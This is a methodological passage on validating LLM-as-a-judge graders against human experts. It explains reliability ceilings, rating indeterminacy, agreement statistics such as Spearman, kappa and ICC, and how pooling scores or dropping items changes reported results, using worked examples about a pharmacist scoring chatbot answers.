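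A grader can agree with the average of two experts' scores more closely than the experts agree with each other, although researchers often treat the agreement between two people as the most a grader could achieve. In the table, two experts with a reliability of 0.37 correlate at 0.37 with each other, while a perfect grader would correlate at 0.73 with their average. Uto found the same pattern in ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by learners of English, using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement between two raters averaged 0.501, and the estimated ceiling for a grader was 0.816. A scoring model trained on the essays reached 0.538, which is above the agreement between two raters but below the 0.577 that Uto estimates one more rater would reach against the average.

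In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the grader correlated better with the average of 16 experts than the experts did with one another across all 120 possible pairs. An ordinary 17th expert would probably do the same, because the average of 16 people's scores contains much less random error than one person's scores. It would be fairer to compare the grader and a single expert with the same average, as the alternative annotator test described in a later section does.

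Bavaresco and colleagues report an "upper bound" based on how well single raters match the combined human judgment, but this too describes a typical rater, and a model can exceed it. On a set of generated recipes, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.78, above the upper bound of 0.65.

### A test with 80 raters

The reliability of 0.37 comes from Uehara (2026), *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, which used an archive of 140 short recordings of people speaking English in a role-play about part-time jobs. About 80 trained raters had scored every recording from 0 to 10 on ten criteria, including fluency. Few comparison sets have nearly this many raters, and having so many allowed Uehara to check the theory against measured results.

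For fluency, the scores of two raters had an average Spearman correlation of 0.39, but the average of all 80 raters' scores had a reliability of 0.979. One rater's expected correlation with the group average was √(0.371 × 0.979) = 0.60, where 0.371 is the reliability of a single rater, and the measured average was 0.62. The maximum, for a perfect scorer, was √0.979 = 0.99.

Uehara's automatic scorer combines five measurements of speech, such as the proportion of time spent silent, with a fluency score from a DeepSeek model that reads the transcript and a summary of the pauses. On the 130 learners' recordings with usable audio, the measurements alone had a correlation of 0.764 with the raters' average, the model alone 0.774, and the two combined 0.818. The combined scorer agreed with the group better than 81% of the individual raters did, though the best rater reached 0.88. Uehara compared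 each rater with the average of the others. Including a rater's own score in that average would have inflated the correlation, especially in a smaller group.

Uehara used the human scores only to test the scorer, and relied on earlier research to decide whether each speech measurement should raise or lower the score. Uehara also tried three ways of describing pauses to the model and chose the best one afterwards, but this hardly affected the result, because combining the measurements with the worst description still gave 0.815.

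Dividing 0.818 by the ceiling gives a corrected correlation of 0.83. With only three typical raters in the archive, the same scorer's expected correlation would have been 0.83 × 0.80 = 0.66, and with one rater it would have been about 0.50. A reader who saw 0.50 in one study and 0.82 in another could easily conclude that the second scorer was much better, even if both studies had used the same scorer.

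The median rater correlated with the group at 0.73, well above the mean of 0.62, so some raters must have done much worse than most. A correlation of 0.73 implies a reliability of about 0.54, and three raters that good would raise the ceiling from 0.80 to 0.88. Finding or training better raters can therefore help as much as hiring several more.

### When the correction misleads

The formulas assume that the experts' errors are random, unrelated to one another and about equally large. They also treat the scores as roughly an interval scale, where the step from 1 to 2 means as much as the step from 4 to 5.

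The most serious failure occurs when the experts share a bias. If every pharmacist gives long answers too much credit, they will agree closely, and the formula will give a high reliability partly because of their bias. Uto points out that a scorer without this bias could then never reach the calculated ceiling. A grader that also favours long answers might come closer to it, and correcting its correlation would make the shared bias look even more like good grading.

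Reliability also depends on the sample. If the developer measures it on answers of every quality and then tests the grader only on good ones, the ceiling will be too high and the correction too small. With few items, the reliability estimate can be far off in either direction. For example, an observed correlation of 0.70 and an estimated reliability of 0.40 give a corrected correlation of 1.11, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

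The derivation is for Pearson correlation, but many studies apply it to Spearman correlation. In Uehara's data, the prediction was off by only 0.02. Using it for Spearman is riskier when most responses get one of two scores, because so many are tied.

The corrected correlation shouldn't replace the observed one. It estimates how closely the grader's scores follow the judgment the experts share. Like any correlation, it doesn't show whether the grader is more lenient than the experts.

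### When more than one score is defensible

Two experts can give the same response different scores without either being mistaken, but all of the above assumes that each response has one true score. The answer about the missed tablet, for example, doesn't say what to do if the patient keeps forgetting. Under the rubric, it deserves a 4 if that omission is minor and a 3 if it is important, and a pharmacist could reasonably defend either score.

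A single rater can consider several ratings of the same answer correct. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It differs from ordinary disagreement, which occurs between raters. Most studies hide it by making the rater choose one rating. They could instead ask for a response set, meaning every rating the rater would accept.

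Their figures show that a forced choice loses information. Suppose 100 pharmacists decide whether an answer is safe to send. Twenty would accept only "yes", 50 only "no", and 30 either. If those 30 have to choose and split evenly, 35 pharmacists answer "yes" and 65 answer "no", although 50 consider "yes" acceptable. A group in which nobody accepted both answers could produce the same split, but then only 35 would consider "yes" acceptable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish these cases unless raters have instructions for what to do when more than one answer fits.

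This can affect which grader looks best, because models settle such cases differently from people and from one another. In an experiment with 11 rating tasks and eight models, the clearest example was judging whether comments were toxic. When the researchers compared forced choices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and Mistral Small seventh. When they took response sets into account, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions matched human ones 30% less well than Mistral Small's.

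However, the researchers simulated the human response sets in this experiment because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. They assumed various probabilities that someone who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. They also defined a good decision in terms of response sets, which favours measures based on those sets. The experiment shows that relying on forced choices can lead to picking the wrong grader, but not how often this happens in practice.

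The simplest remedy is a clearer rubric. The pharmacist's rubric could state that failing to mention repeated missed doses counts as a minor omission, or tell raters to choose the lower score when two seem to fit. If that isn't possible, the experts can mark every score they would defend. Guerdan and colleagues estimate that collecting both kinds of rating for just 100 items recovers most of the benefit. Their method applies to scales with a few fixed options, not to scores from 1 to 100.

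### What happens when researchers combine or drop scores

Researchers usually combine several experts' scores into one before comparing it with the grader's score. Suppose two pharmacists give an answer 4 and a third, who thinks it is dangerous, gives it 1. The average is 3 and the majority score is 4, so if the pass mark is 4, the answer passes only when the majority score is used. Neither combined score shows the third pharmacist's concern.

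Averaging scores usually raises the reported correlation because it reduces random error and leaves fewer ties. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Mistral Large grade the relevance of the SummEval news summaries, which three experts had each scored. The model's Spearman correlation was 0.42 with a single expert and 0.54 with the median of the three. The correlation between the mean of the model's repeated scores and the mean of the experts' scores was 0.61.

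*M-GATE* similarly averages the scores from three graders and the scores from three people. The average correlation between one grader and one person was about 0.65, lower than the 0.83 between graders. A developer who uses only one grader shouldn't rely on results for the average of three.

A majority vote also removes occasional slips, but it hides how close the vote was. Elangovan and colleagues show how this can make a grader look better than it is, using a dataset in which five people judged whether one sentence followed from another. They used Krippendorff's alpha to compare the people's agreement with one another to Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement with the majority.

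| Items | Share of items | People with one another | Model with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Overall, the model appears to match people slightly better than they match one another because of the disputed items, where people agreed so little that almost any grader could do as well. Even a random label has a chance of matching one of two people who disagree. The human agreement of 1.00 on the unanimous items isn't a fair target, because the researchers selected those items for perfect agreement, and a sixth person would probably have disagreed on some of them. But the model still gave a different answer from all five people on 11% of these items, and a developer should look at those errors first.

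Dropping items on which the experts disagree can raise or lower the model's measured agreement with them, depending on the statistic. Elangovan and colleagues kept only the 12% of news summaries on whose coherence all three experts agreed. Mistral Large's Spearman correlation with the experts' median then rose from 0.56 to 0.62, but Krippendorff's alpha, which also counts the distance between scores, fell from 0.49 to 0.35. The experts agreed most often on very good and very bad summaries, but the model never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5. It could therefore rank these summaries roughly correctly while giving many of them the wrong score.

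A few disputed answers can have a large effect on a small study's results. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and three models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Agreement among the models, measured by alpha, was 2.1 times agreement among the examiners. Without three answers that raised an issue the marking regulations didn't cover, alpha was 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners. Keeping all 15 answers but leaving out one examiner raised the examiners' alpha to 0.76. Someone who saw only the 12-answer result would conclude that examiners and models are about equally consistent, and would miss that the examiners disagreed sharply where the regulations gave no guidance.

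Those are the cases where a law student might appeal or a patient might get conflicting advice, so a developer should keep them and report them separately. Readers should also check how many items a study left out, since *No Free Labels* dropped 14% (a later section covers this paper).

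## Measuring agreement with Spearman correlation and other statistics

Once the experts have scored the comparison set, the developer has two columns of numbers and has to work out how closely they agree. The answer depends heavily on the statistic. Suppose a pharmacist and a grader have each scored eight of the chatbot's answers on the five-point scale:

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
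|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist's score | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Grader's score | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Pharmacist's rank | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Grader's rank | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The grader gave the same score as the pharmacist to only two answers, F and H, yet the Spearman correlation is 0.86, which most studies would report as a success. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, a plan for a review of health and educational measurement, distinguishes "reliability" (telling items apart) from "agreement" (giving the same item identical scores).

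### Comparing the order

Spearman's correlation (ρ) compares ranks instead of scores. Answers with the same score share the average of the places they take up. The grader's four 4s take up places 3 to 6, so each has a rank of 4.5. The formula is

ρ = Σ(R_i − R̄)(S_i − S̄) / √(Σ(R_i − R̄)² × Σ(S_i − S̄)²)

R_i is the pharmacist's rank for answer i, S_i is the grader's, and R̄ and S̄ are the average ranks, both 4.5 here. The pharmacist ranks answer A 3.5 places below average and the grader ranks it 3 below, so the product is 10.5. The eight products (10.5, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 and 10.5) add up to 33. The squared distances from the average add up to 40.5 for the pharmacist and 36 for the grader, so ρ = 33 / √(40.5 × 36) = 0.86.

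Some papers, including the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), define Spearman by a shortcut based on d_i, the difference between an answer's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd_i² / (n(n² − 1))

*LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, notes that this shortcut equals the full formula only when there are no ties. Here it gives 0.875, which is slightly too high.

Pearson's correlation (r) uses the same calculation on the scores themselves. With x_i for the pharmacist's score and y_i for the grader's,

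r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² × Σ(y_i − ȳ)²) = 6 / √(12 × 4) = 0.87

Pearson correlation measures how close the points come to a straight line, so a grader that orders everything correctly but bunches its scores at one end can have a perfect Spearman correlation and a lower Pearson one. Pearson is also sensitive to extreme values. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), a study of how to test automatic graders of translations, shows that adding a single extreme point to noisy data can produce a Pearson correlation of 0.99. Such distortion is less of a risk on a five-point scale than on one from 0 to 100.

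Kendall's tau-b looks at every possible pair of answers. Let C be the number of pairs that the pharmacist and the grader put in the same order, D the number they put in opposite orders, T_x the number tied only by the pharmacist, and T_y the number tied only by the grader. Then

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_x)(C + D + T_y))

Eight answers make 28 pairs. The pharmacist and the grader put 18 in the same order and none in opposite orders. The pharmacist alone ties two pairs, the grader alone ties seven, and both tie D with E. So τ_b = 18 / √(20 × 25) = 0.80. Tau-b is usually lower than Spearman on the same scores, so a tau of 0.6 in one study doesn't necessarily mean weaker agreement than a Spearman of 0.7 in another.

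### Comparing the scores themselves

Exact match is the share of answers on which the two scores are identical, here 2 out of 8, or 25%. It is easy to understand, but the result depends on what counts as a match. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes a grader that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

Two people who scored at random would also match sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

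κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matches and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. Of the eight answers, the pharmacist gave two a 3, two a 4 and one a 5, while the grader gave two a 3, four a 4 and two a 5. The expected share is (2 × 2 + 2 × 4 + 1 × 2) / 64 = 0.22, so κ is 0.04, which means their agreement is barely above chance.

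That result is harsh for a grader that never reversed the order of two answers, because plain kappa counts an error of one point the same as an error of four. *Optimizing Reliability of Real-Time Sonographic Examination and Scoring of Joint Synovitis*, a study of ultrasound scores for arthritis, makes the same objection. On its scale of 0 to 3, plain kappa treats a disagreement between 0 and 3 like one between 2 and 3.

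Quadratic weighted kappa penalises each mismatch by the square of its size:

κ_w = 1 − (average of (x_i − y_i)²) / (average of (x_i − y_j)² over all i and j)

The numerator compares the two scores for the same answer. The denominator compares every score from the pharmacist with every score from the grader, 64 combinations, to show how large the differences would be by chance. The averages are 1.5 and 3.0, so κ_w is 0.50. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses this version of kappa for its ordered scores and compares the result with the ten kappas between pairs of its five experts, rather than with a fixed cut-off.

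Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form but can handle more than two raters and missing scores:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between scores for the same answer, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two scores in the whole pool. With squared differences, D_o is 1.5 and D_e is 2.67, so α is 0.44. Counting every mismatch equally lowers α to 0.05, so researchers who report α should specify which version they used.

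The intraclass correlation (ICC) also comes in several forms. For one expert and one grader, the two most useful are

consistency ICC = 2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y²)

agreement ICC = 2s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + M² − s_d²/n)

Here s_x² and s_y² are the variances of the two sets of scores, s_xy is their covariance, M is the difference between their averages, and s_d² is the variance of the differences between paired scores. The consistency version is 1.71 / 2.29 = 0.75. The agreement version is 1.71 / (2.29 + 1 − 0.07) = 0.53, because it also includes the one-point gap between the averages. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both. If the consistency version is clearly higher, as it is here, one rater is systematically more generous.

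The simplest measure is the mean absolute error, the average size of the difference:

MAE = Σ|x_i − y_i| / n = 8 / 8 = 1.0

It helps to report the average difference with its sign as well. Here it is +1.0, the same as the mean absolute error, so every wrong score was too high. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B had a mean absolute error of 27.7 points and an average difference of +23.0, so it was mostly too lenient. Qwen 2.5 7B had a mean absolute error of 18.6 and an average difference of +9.5, so more of its errors cancelled out.

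### Why a lenient grader can still have a high correlation

The table compares the grader with two others. One gives every answer one point less than the first, and the other gives every answer a 3. Alpha here uses squared differences.

| Measure | Original grader | One point lower | Always 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.86 | 0.86 | undefined |
| Pearson | 0.87 | 0.87 | undefined |
| Tau-b | 0.80 | 0.80 | undefined |
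| Exact match | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Kappa | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Agreement ICC | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Subtracting a point from each of the grader's scores doesn't change any of the three correlations, because the order of the answers and the spacing between them stay the same. But it can change which answers reach patients. Suppose only answers scoring at least 4 may be sent. The pharmacist would approve F, G and H. The original grader also approves C, D and E, although the pharmacist gave C a 2, which means it contains an error that could mislead the patient. The grader therefore stops only two of the five answers it should stop. With one point subtracted, it stops all five, but it also stops F.

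The last column shows the opposite problem. A grader that gives every answer a 3 has the same exact match and mean absolute error as the original, even though it gives dangerous and perfect answers the same score. The error can be small simply because most scores are near the middle and the grader always gives a score close to that.

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) averaged the marks of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 1,151 school and textbook questions. The average error was 12.7% of the available marks when the prompt contained no solution and 31.6% when it contained a deliberately wrong one. The Spearman correlation with human marks fell only from 0.85 to 0.77, so most of the increase in error would not have been visible from the correlation alone.

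For essays, the error alone was misleading. The models gave marks out of 100 to 55 sets of short physics essays. When the prompt included the course guidance and examples already marked by people, the error fell from 13.4 marks to 3.2, less than half the average difference between two human markers (6.8). But the Spearman correlation was near zero both before (0.09) and after (0.03). With the examples, the models gave marks in roughly the right range but still didn't rank the essays as the human markers did.

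The human markers also hardly agreed on the order of the essays, with an average correlation of 0.05, which partly explains the models' low agreement with them. A single marker's scores had a reliability of 0.035. By the formulas in the previous section, the average of five such markers' scores has a reliability of 0.15 and an agreement ceiling of about 0.39, so this comparison set could not have shown that a grader ranks essays well.

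### What ties do to rank correlations

In the tablet example, the grader never puts two answers in the wrong order, yet Spearman is 0.86 and tau-b is 0.80. Both are below 1 mainly because the grader ties seven pairs of answers that the pharmacist scores differently. A grader that uses only a few of the available scores will have a lower correlation for this reason, even if it makes no other mistakes.

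Such ties are common. In data from a translation competition, GPT-4 gave the same score to 47–70% of pairs of translations of the same sentence, depending on the language, while an older type of grader that produces decimals tied at most 1.3%. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag point out that many of GPT-4's ties may have been right, since professional translators also tied 42–53% of the pairs, but rank correlations give no credit for correct ties.

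They illustrate the problem with six translations that experts scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One grader gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it gets only the order of the last two wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it scores four translations differently that the experts considered equal. Tau-b is nevertheless almost the same, at 0.78 for the first grader and 0.77 for the second. They propose pairwise accuracy instead, which is the share of pairs that the grader correctly orders or ties. The first grader gets 14 out of 15 pairs right (93%) and the second gets 9 (60%). In the tablet example, pairwise accuracy is 19 out of 28, or 68%.

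Pairwise accuracy unfairly penalizes a grader that produces decimals, such as the probability-weighted scores of 3.9 and 4.2 in the section on scoring, because such a grader almost never gives two answers the same score. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag therefore choose a minimum difference and treat any two scores closer than that as tied. *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024) uses the same method, partly because human ratings on short scales often tie.

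If either the grader or the expert gives every item the same score, the correlation is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Researchers who calculate one correlation per question and average them usually leave these questions out, which can badly distort the result. When Deutsch, Foster and Freitag rounded one grader's scores to a few whole numbers, its average correlation rose sharply, because the correlations for the questions with the hardest distinctions became undefined and were dropped. Researchers who average correlations should therefore report how many questions they left out.

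Ties also make the result depend on very few answers. Suppose an expert gives 90 answers a 5 and ten answers a 4. The grader also gives ten 4s, but only five go to the same answers as the expert's. Exact match is 90%, while Spearman and kappa are both 0.44. If the grader matched two more of the expert's 4s, exact match would rise only to 94%, but Spearman and kappa would rise from a mediocre 0.44 to a respectable 0.67.

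Some specialists are wary of kappa because it depends on how common each score is. An expert panel voted on which statistics to prefer for *COSMIN Risk of Bias tool to assess the quality of studies*, a guide to judging research on health measurements. Only 67% supported weighted kappa for ordered scores, and 56% supported kappa for yes-or-no labels. Panelists recommended publishing how often each rater used each score, which would let a reader see that 90 of the 100 answers got a 5.

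### Why a narrow range of quality lowers the correlation

The tablet example also shows the effect described in the previous section. If the developer keeps only the four middling answers, D to G, the Spearman correlation drops from 0.86 to 0.58. The mean absolute error also drops, from 1.0 to 0.75, so the grader's scores are closer to the pharmacist's on these answers even though the correlation is lower.

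A few very bad items raise the correlation. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) re-examined a test in which a model and people had ranked 75 search systems with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. Some of the systems were so poor that almost any grader would have put them last. Without the bottom 15, tau was 0.84, so the model and the people disagreed about which system was better in roughly 8% of pairs. That is still a good result, but a developer choosing between the best systems needs to know how well the grader tells those apart.

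A narrow range of quality also lowers agreement rates. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced the MT-Bench set of chatbot questions, found that GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70% of verdicts when two chatbots were close in quality and on nearly 100% when they were far apart. In the Japanese school assessment from the previous section, the correlation went from near zero to −0.60 when the researchers left out the open-weight models. When models differ this little, a few marks can change even the sign of the correlation.

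### What a significant p-value means

Many papers print a p-value beside the correlation. It is the probability of getting a correlation at least this far from zero if the two sets of scores were unrelated. It comes from

t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

where n is the number of items, and a larger t means a smaller p-value. As n grows, even a weak correlation becomes significant. At the usual 5% level, 30 items need a correlation of about 0.36, 100 items need 0.20 and 1,000 items need only 0.06. Hardly anyone doubts that a capable model's scores have something to do with quality, so ruling out a correlation of zero isn't much of an achievement. The lenient grader in the tablet example manages it with just eight answers (p is about 0.006).

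A small p-value doesn't show that a grader is reliable, because a weak correlation can also produce one. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) compares its grader with human raters on 100 outputs and concludes from the tiny p-values that the grader is reliable. For factuality, the Pearson correlation was 0.88, with a p-value of 3.4 × 10⁻³⁴. The grader may well be reliable, since the correlations are high and the average scores are close (3.21 and 3.17 for factuality), but with 100 items a correlation of 0.35 would also have had a p-value below 0.001. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Llama 3 8B's correlation of 0.275 was clearly above zero, but its scores were still 23 points too high on average.

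A high p-value can be just as misleading when the sample is small. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* reports a Spearman correlation of 0.60 (p = 0.28) between the grader's and people's average scores for five models. With so few models, only an almost perfect correlation would have been statistically significant.

According to *Raiders of the Lost Correlation*, a guide for medical researchers, people in medicine often call a correlation above 0.7 "very strong". Verbal labels like this don't solve the problem, because the lenient grader would also be labelled "very strong".

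### What happened with 21 graders

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested how much the choice of statistic matters, using about 541,000 judgments from 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models compared pairs of responses from three benchmarks: MT-Bench, where people say which chatbot answer they prefer; JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct; and RewardBench, where one answer is already known to be better. Because the models didn't score single responses, the figures don't transfer directly to pointwise grading, but the problem with the statistics does.

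On MT-Bench, exact match was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every grader. The best grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an exact match of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.51. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

The formula for kappa doesn't support Norman and colleagues' explanation of the gap between percent agreement and kappa. They attribute the gap to chance agreement and say that MT-Bench's evenly balanced labels widen it. Because MT-Bench has three possible labels (A, B and tie), they put chance agreement at about one third. At that rate, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / 0.67, or about 0.78, but the typical grader's kappa was below 0.5.

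Most of the difference between exact match and kappa probably comes from ties. The exact-match figure leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa includes those pairs. A kappa of 0.48 with three labels corresponds to about 65% agreement. This is close to the result in the original MT-Bench study, where GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of votes with ties included and 85% without them. When GPT-4 scored each response separately and the higher score won, the figures were 60% and 85%. The warning about exact match is sound, but comparing the two statistics first requires checking that they cover the same items.

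The order of the graders also changed between benchmarks. Ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to fifth. Eleven of the 21 graders moved at least four places between at least one pair of benchmarks. Some of this movement means little, because the kappas on MT-Bench all lay between 0.38 and 0.51, so a tiny difference could move a grader several places. On JudgeBench they ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, so Llama's poor result there is harder to dismiss. A developer can't assume that the best grader on a public benchmark will also be best for questions about tablets.

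Norman and colleagues also measured alpha between repeated runs of the same grader. Qwen 3 8B had the highest value on MT-Bench, 0.992, but a kappa of only 0.29 with the correct labels on JudgeBench. It also strongly favoured one position when comparing responses. An alpha figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it measures a grader's agreement with people or with itself.

### Matching the measure to the use

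For ranking, such as choosing the best of several answers or versions of a chatbot, Spearman or tau-b is the natural measure, with pairwise accuracy as a check when there are many ties. A lenient grader is acceptable for ranking as long as it is equally lenient to everything. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), 13 graders marked nine models' answers to trivia questions, with the correct answers in the prompt. Mistral 7B agreed only moderately with people on single answers (0.66 on Scott's pi, which is closely related to kappa), but its ranking of the nine models had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking. Such a correlation depends heavily on which scores go into it, as the next section explains.

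If answers have to reach a pass mark, the developer should convert both sets of scores to pass or fail and count wrong passes and wrong fails separately. In the tablet example, the grader passes three answers that should fail and fails none that should pass. Kappa for these verdicts is 0.33, but the two counts are more useful because sending a patient bad advice is worse than holding back a good answer. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes the same point about ratings of faces, where raters have to agree on the actual scores if the cut-off is a fixed number.

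When grades are averaged, as in a chatbot's monthly score, the signed average difference between the model's grades and the experts' matters most, because averaging doesn't remove leniency. The mean absolute error can't separate leniency from random error. If a model agrees with experts on 90% of right-or-wrong labels and all its mistakes are generous, the average will be 10 percentage points too high.

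When individual scores matter, as in feedback to a student, quadratic weighted kappa or the agreement ICC is a reasonable single measure, and the mean absolute error shows the typical error in points. Many projects need more than one measure because they use their scores in more than one way. *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that make charts, uses weighted kappa or Krippendorff's alpha for single criteria, the agreement ICC for whole tasks and tau-b for its ranking of agents. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) first tests graders with Pearson's correlation and then checks whether their average kappa with people is within one standard deviation of the average kappa between people, which was 0.80.

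*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, shows why similar average scores don't guarantee similar pass rates. For solutions that people wrote without AI, its grader gave an average of 50.0 out of 100 and human graders gave 50.7, but the grader passed 52% and the human graders 63%. With only about 60 grades on each side, chance could explain much of that gap, but many solutions were close to the pass mark, where a few points decide the result.

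## Which scores are pooled before the correlation is taken

A developer who has chosen a statistic still has to decide which scores go into it together. Suppose a grader and a pharmacist have both scored several chatbots' answers to the same questions. The Spearman correlation between their scores can then mean at least three things:

- Item-level (or pooled) correlation: one correlation over every answer to every question.
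- Within-prompt correlation: a separate correlation among the answers to each question, averaged over the questions.
- System-level correlation: the correlation between the chatbots' average scores.

If x_ij is the grader's score for chatbot i's answer to question j, z_ij is the pharmacist's, and c is any correlation, then for N chatbots and M questions

item-level = c(all N × M pairs of x_ij and z_ij)

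within-prompt = (1/M) Σ_j c(x_1j … x_Nj, z_1j … z_Nj)

system-level = c(x̄_1 … x̄_N, z̄_1 … z̄_N)

How scores are pooled can matter more than which correlation statistic is used. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) ranked 32 automatic graders by how well their scores for the SummEval news summaries correlated with human scores. Changing how the scores were pooled altered the rankings more than replacing Spearman with Pearson or Kendall.

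### How easy questions raise the pooled figure

Here the pharmacist and the grader have scored two chatbots, A and B, on four questions:

| Question | Pharmacist: A | Pharmacist: B | Grader: A | Grader: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I take the tablet with food? | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Do I need to keep it in the fridge? | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Is it safe with my new heart medicine? | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| How do I stop taking it? | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

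Both chatbots do well on the first two questions and badly on the last two, and the grader's scores reflect this. Over all eight answers, the Spearman correlation is 0.80 and the Pearson correlation is 0.90. But the pharmacist prefers A on every question, while the grader prefers A on two and B on two. With two answers per question, the correlation is 1 if the grader orders them correctly and −1 if it doesn't, so the within-prompt average is 0, the expected result of random guessing. The grader also gives both chatbots an average of 3.0, although the pharmacist's average is one point higher for A than for B.

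Something similar happened in a 2024 competition for automatic graders of translations. One entry, included as a check, received the sentence to be translated but not the translation, so it gave every translation of a sentence the same score. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports that the entry's pooled Pearson correlation with expert scores was still 0.262, which put it 13th of 26 and ahead of BLEU. The entry could only predict which sentences were hard to translate, and its within-sentence score was 0.

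### Choosing the best of several responses

In best-of-N selection, developers generate several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Only the ranking of responses to the same prompt matters for this choice. Landesberg tested the method on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses: two from the same Llama model, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored each response from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores supplied with the data.

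The pooled correlation was 0.47. Landesberg also calculated the correlation within prompts, by subtracting each prompt's average from its scores and correlating what was left, and it was only 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores, so agreement within prompts contributed only 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06, of the 0.47.

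To measure what this means for selection, Landesberg calculated how much of the possible gain the grader's choices recovered:

recovery = (quality of the grader's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best responses − quality of random picks)

In the table above, the pharmacist's scores average 3.5 for the best answers and 3.0 for both a random pick and the grader's picks, so recovery is 0. In Landesberg's experiment, recovery was 21.0%. GPT-5 picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

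Ties were part of the problem, because two responses to the same prompt got equal scores two-thirds of the time. In a test on 500 prompts, averaging five scores per response cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. But accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the mistakes had another cause.

The pooled correlation was higher than the within-prompt one for all five graders that Landesberg tried on a 500-prompt sample:

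| Grader | Pooled | Within-prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Developers usually draw all the candidates from one model, and the gap may be larger in that case. In a pilot that did so, the pooled correlation was 0.70 and recovery was only 2.2%, though the pilot had just 24 prompts.

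The results also depend on which responses are tested. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the grader was no better at telling the good responses apart.

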